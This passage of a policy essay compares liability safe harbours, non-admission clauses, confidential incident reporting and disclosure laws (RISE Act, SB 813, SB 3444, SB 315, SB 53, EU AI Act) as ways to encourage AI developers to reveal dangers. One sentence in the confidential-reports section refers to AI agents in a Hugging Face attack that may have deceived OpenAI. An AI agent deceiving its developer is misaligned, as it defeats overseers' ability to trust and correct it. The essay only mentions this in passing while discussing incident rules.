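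NASA's system mainly protects individuals. Airlines can disclose their own violations directly to the FAA, which waives penalties if they stop the violation and correct its cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks in 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying uninspected planes for several days, and six of the 46 turned out to have cracks. Southwest later paid $7.5m to settle the case. Making protection conditional on fixing a danger therefore does little good unless somebody checks that the company has fixed it.

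### Conditions of protection

The main schemes differ in what they ask of the person or company that discloses, though none of them stops victims from suing.

| Scheme | Who receives the information | What stays punishable | Must the danger be fixed? | What victims can use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA penalty reductions | The regulator | Financial gains, repeat violations and serious harm | Yes | Generally the disclosure as well as other evidence |
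| State audit privilege | Often nobody outside the company | Violations that others can prove without the audit | Often | Evidence other than the audit |
| Apology laws | The patient | The medical error | No | Evidence other than the protected apology |
| Hospital safety reports | An outside safety organisation | Errors that others can prove without the report | No | Medical records and testimony |
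| NASA reports | An agency that can't punish | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and incompetence | No | Other evidence, since NASA removes the names |

The EPA requires the most from companies that disclose violations and gives them the least protection, which may help explain why they reported mainly small ones. But stronger protection has a drawback for injured people. If a company finds a leak and an audit privilege lets it keep the report secret, neighbours may never learn what made them ill. NASA's system largely avoids this problem because it gives no immunity for accidents, which account for most of the victims.

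### Precautions that customers can see

None of these schemes protects a company's sales. Most avoid the issue by keeping customers from learning which company had the safety problem, but a manufacturer can't fit a guard to a machine, or restrict who may buy it, without customers noticing. Lawmakers could compensate the company with lower liability, as the safe harbour did in the worked example, but they can't stop customers from concluding that the machine is dangerous.

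Experience with audit privileges suggests that protecting information can still help where companies mainly fear the courts. The protection would work better for products whose injuries have an obvious cause. A worker who loses a finger to a machine already knows what caused the injury, so learning that the maker later added a guard gives the worker little more reason to sue. Someone who had a heart attack while taking a drug may not suspect the drug until the maker adds a warning. Like a patient who receives an apology, that person could then look for other evidence, even if no jury heard about the warning.

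A rule protecting visible precautions could more easily require companies to fix the danger than apology laws or NASA's system could, because the precaution is itself the fix. Lawmakers could protect a manufacturer that fits an effective guard to a machine, but not one that only admits the machine needs a guard. They would still have to decide whether to protect companies whose machines had already hurt people. The EPA and the FAA both exclude cases of serious harm from the protection they offer, which is fair to victims but leaves out the companies with the most to fear from an admission.

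NASA's method could help before any company takes a visible precaution. Manufacturers could report a hazard in confidence to an independent body, which could then advise the whole industry to fit guards without naming the source. If every manufacturer followed the advice, the guards would reveal no more about any one machine than if the law required them. But a manufacturer that ignored the advice might attract customers who thought its unguarded machine was safer.

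## Safe harbours and other remedies proposed for AI developers

Since 2025, lawmakers in Washington, California and Illinois have proposed shielding AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish safety information or pass an outside check. None of the three proposals has become law with its liability protection included. California, New York and Illinois have instead set disclosure rules for large developers and left injured people free to sue.

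### The RISE Act and SB 813

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act* in June 2025. It covers errors an AI system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, a developer qualifies for the safe harbour by publishing a model card (a summary of the model's uses and limits) and a model specification (a statement of how the model should behave), and by telling professionals how the model can fail. The developer may redact trade secrets if it justifies doing so.

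The developer also has to update these documents within 30 days of finding a significant new way the model fails, and gets no protection if it was reckless or committed fraud, as Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* explains. The 30-day rule directly addresses the fear of admissions, because a developer that kept quiet about a new fault would lose its immunity, although customers would still read about the fault if the developer disclosed it.

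In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and said professionals remain responsible for their advice. A patient could therefore still sue the doctor, but might recover nothing for an error that even a careful doctor would have missed. The bill would not protect a developer whose model helped a criminal build a weapon. AIP's page tracking the bill, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. Unless Congress acts first, the bill will expire in January 2027.

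California's SB 813 initially offered developers broad protection, but amendments removed it in stages. The March 2025 version would have given developers "civil immunity" for harm from models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. By May, the bill instead offered a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Courts would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless they saw evidence to the contrary. The presumption is weaker than it sounds because a plaintiff who alleges negligence has to produce such evidence anyway, though a certificate might still impress a jury.

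The January 2026 version, as described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), did not include the presumption. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed that version, and the trade group TechNet complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate expert auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A favourable audit will therefore help a developer about as much as other evidence of care. A critical one could help the plaintiff, since the law doesn't keep the auditor's findings out of court. The state has until 2028 to write the rules for choosing auditors.

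### The Illinois bill that divided OpenAI and Anthropic

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, offered developers the most protection from liability for the worst accidents. It covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

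A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release.
- It published a report on the model, with a summary of its risk assessments.

The protocol had to describe the developer's danger thresholds, but needed only "an illustrative summary" of what the developer might do when a model reached one. The bill did not require the safeguards to work. A developer could also skip the publishing conditions for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. That would have rewarded developers for concluding that a new model was no more dangerous than the last.

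OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026, saying that the bill's approach reduces "the risk of serious harm" while letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's state government relations, said a transparency law should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, because developers would have remained liable for smaller accidents and for recklessness. Two law professors Munis interviewed were almost as critical. Anat Lior said that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that plaintiffs would find intent very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil thought developers would get "near total protection" in return for very little.

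In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). She said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards consistent national rules and had said nothing about the safe harbour. That explanation is hard to accept entirely, because the bill's disclosure rules were only conditions for getting the safe harbour. By then both companies had endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, so their public disagreement over liability lasted only about a month. On 22 May, SB 3444 went back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

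OpenAI did not argue in any of these statements that it needed the shield to add or announce safeguards. The episode shows that developers would like less liability, or at least that one of them was willing to accept it, but it isn't evidence that liability kept them from taking precautions.

### Disclosure laws that leave liability in place

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with it each year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days, which should make it harder to move a threshold quietly. Fines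 go up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

Compliance gives a developer no immunity. The law's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies".

The Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, says the law imposes no new liability for harm. But it gives plaintiffs more published policies to cite, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out.

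The European Union's AI Act combines disclosure with a duty to reduce risk. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Kierans and colleagues note. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it is meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

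Following the code doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits by people its model has injured. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can take safety requirements into account, and breaching mandatory ones can lead it to presume the product was defective. A separate directive on AI liability would have gone further, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Confidential reports

These laws keep some of developers' disclosures from the public. Signatories of the EU code send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model but have to publish a summary only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce risk. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

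California, New York and Illinois require developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. California and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests, which should keep most customers and competitors from seeing them, but a plaintiff can still demand the same facts from the developer during discovery. In Illinois, the reports also go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for fines under the law, whereas pilots' reports to NASA don't go to someone who can punish them.

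The Illinois law also doesn't cover many near misses, the kind of event that makes pilots' reports useful. It counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify unless officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

### Could a declaration carry a disclaimer?

Lawmakers could give AI developers a clause like the one for drug makers, under which a report or safeguard is not an admission that the model is dangerous or that the developer was at fault. The Illinois law has no such clause. Under its closest provision, a developer does not break the law by making a false statement about catastrophic risk if it did so reasonably and in good faith. This protects developers equally whether they wrongly call a model safe or dangerous.

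A non-admission clause would limit injured people only slightly, because they could still sue and use other evidence. But it would probably help AI developers less than drug makers, whose reports reveal little about their own views. When a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it is giving its own opinion. If the developer warns in a system card that a model could help a novice build a weapon, and then denies that this is an admission, jurors may still believe the warning.

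A stronger clause could stop plaintiffs from using the declaration to prove a defect or negligence, even if the developer made it before any injury. Rule 407 gives similar protection to repairs, but only those made after an injury. Plaintiffs could still ask for the tests behind the declaration, so even the stronger clause would do little to reassure a developer that mainly fears what those tests show.

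### Which remedy fits which fear

The remedies differ in whether they help with lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

| Remedy | Lawsuits | Regulation | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | Blocks claims within its scope | No direct help | No direct help, though lower liability can make up for them |
| Non-admission clause | Weakens one piece of evidence | No help | No help |
| Confidential incident reports | Make the facts harder to find | Little help, because officials get the reports | Help while the facts stay secret |
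| Disclosure by every large developer | Publishing reveals less, but the contents can still hurt | The same | The same |
| Minimum safeguards for every comparable model | Having the safeguard reveals less | Developers know the rule in advance | Customers can't switch to a similar model without safeguards |

Only the last remedy does much about all three. The American state laws above require developers to describe their own safeguards and follow them, but none requires a specific safeguard. The EU comes closer by requiring developers to reduce systemic risk, though it leaves them considerable choice about how.

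(Some researchers have proposed another kind of safe harbour, which would stop AI companies from suing or banning outsiders who test their models in good faith. It would help people find dangers but would not protect a developer that announces one.)

### Objections and replies

Critics of safe harbours worry that developers will qualify for protection just by completing paperwork. A safe harbour could avoid this by protecting only developers whose safeguards work, but someone would have to judge whether they do. BSA, a software industry group, objected to SB 813 partly because methods for testing AI are immature and the quality of the auditors is uncertain. BSA was arguing against new rules, but the same doubts would make it hard to limit a safe harbour to safeguards that work.

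AI companies also strongly influence the standards. Williams and Freund note that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois will check each developer against its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The Illinois law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

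California dropped independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also dropped them from the RAISE Act. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10m to $1m.

A third worry is that victims will go unpaid. SB 3444 would have removed liability for the accidents that hurt the most people. Its exclusion for recklessness would have helped some victims, but would also have discouraged developers from looking for dangers.

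Compulsory insurance is a better answer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability at the maximum that the industry can insure. Accident victims would get money quickly up to the cap, though Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. A similar scheme for AI may be hard to arrange, since Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Developers could pay into a joint fund to cover part of the gap.

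Developers can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing information as well as trade secrets. The Illinois law requires them to explain each redaction, keep the original for five years and show the auditor everything reasonably necessary. But they can redact even the copy of the audit report they send to the state, so officials may have to trust the auditor.

### Whether to declare that a model has crossed a threshold

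Suppose a developer has tested a new model and can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. If the developer declares that the model has crossed it, the safeguards and the delayed launch will cost $300m. The developer also expects to lose $40m in sales, $50m from possible government restrictions and $30m in smaller lawsuits over an earlier model, because plaintiffs will cite the declaration. The safeguards would cut its expected liability for a catastrophe from $500m to $150m. With these invented figures, declaring costs $420m and saves $350m, so the developer says nothing and launches without the safeguards.

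| Rule | Cost of declaring | Catastrophe liability saved | Developer's gain from declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $420m | $350m | −$70m |
| Non-admission clause that works perfectly | $390m | $350m | −$40m |
| Shield like the one in SB 3444 | $420m | $0 | −$420m |
| Shield that halves liability only if an auditor finds the safeguards effective | $420m | $425m | $5m |
| Same safeguards required on every comparable model | $240m | $350m | $110m |

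The shield in SB 3444 would make matters much worse. As long as the developer followed its own protocol and wasn't reckless, it would owe nothing for a catastrophe, whether or not it added the safeguards. It would therefore lose its main financial reason to add them. If its tests had clearly shown the danger, it could have lost the shield by hiding the result. But the bill would not have created that pressure when results were unclear, as they are here and have often been in practice.

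Making the shield depend on effective safeguards narrowly reverses this effect. The result is better in the last row because competitors also have to wait, which halves the assumed cost of the delay and safeguards to $150m, and because few customers can find a similar model without safeguards, which cuts lost sales to $10m.

That result depends on competitors being honest about their own models. If each developer decides for itself whether its model is comparable, one that denies the danger can still launch first. The Illinois fine for a misleading statement is at most $1m for a first violation, far less than the $70m that this developer saves by staying silent, and the good-faith exception might spare it the fine.

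Lawmakers could take the decision whether to test away from developers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models, so that policy prevents harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". A finding by government testers would be weaker evidence of what the developer believed, and competitors would face the same tests. The finding could still frighten customers, and the testers would depend on the developer for access and probably for some expertise.

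The EU's computing threshold is harder to dispute because it doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. For the same reason, customers and courts learn almost nothing from a model crossing it about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.
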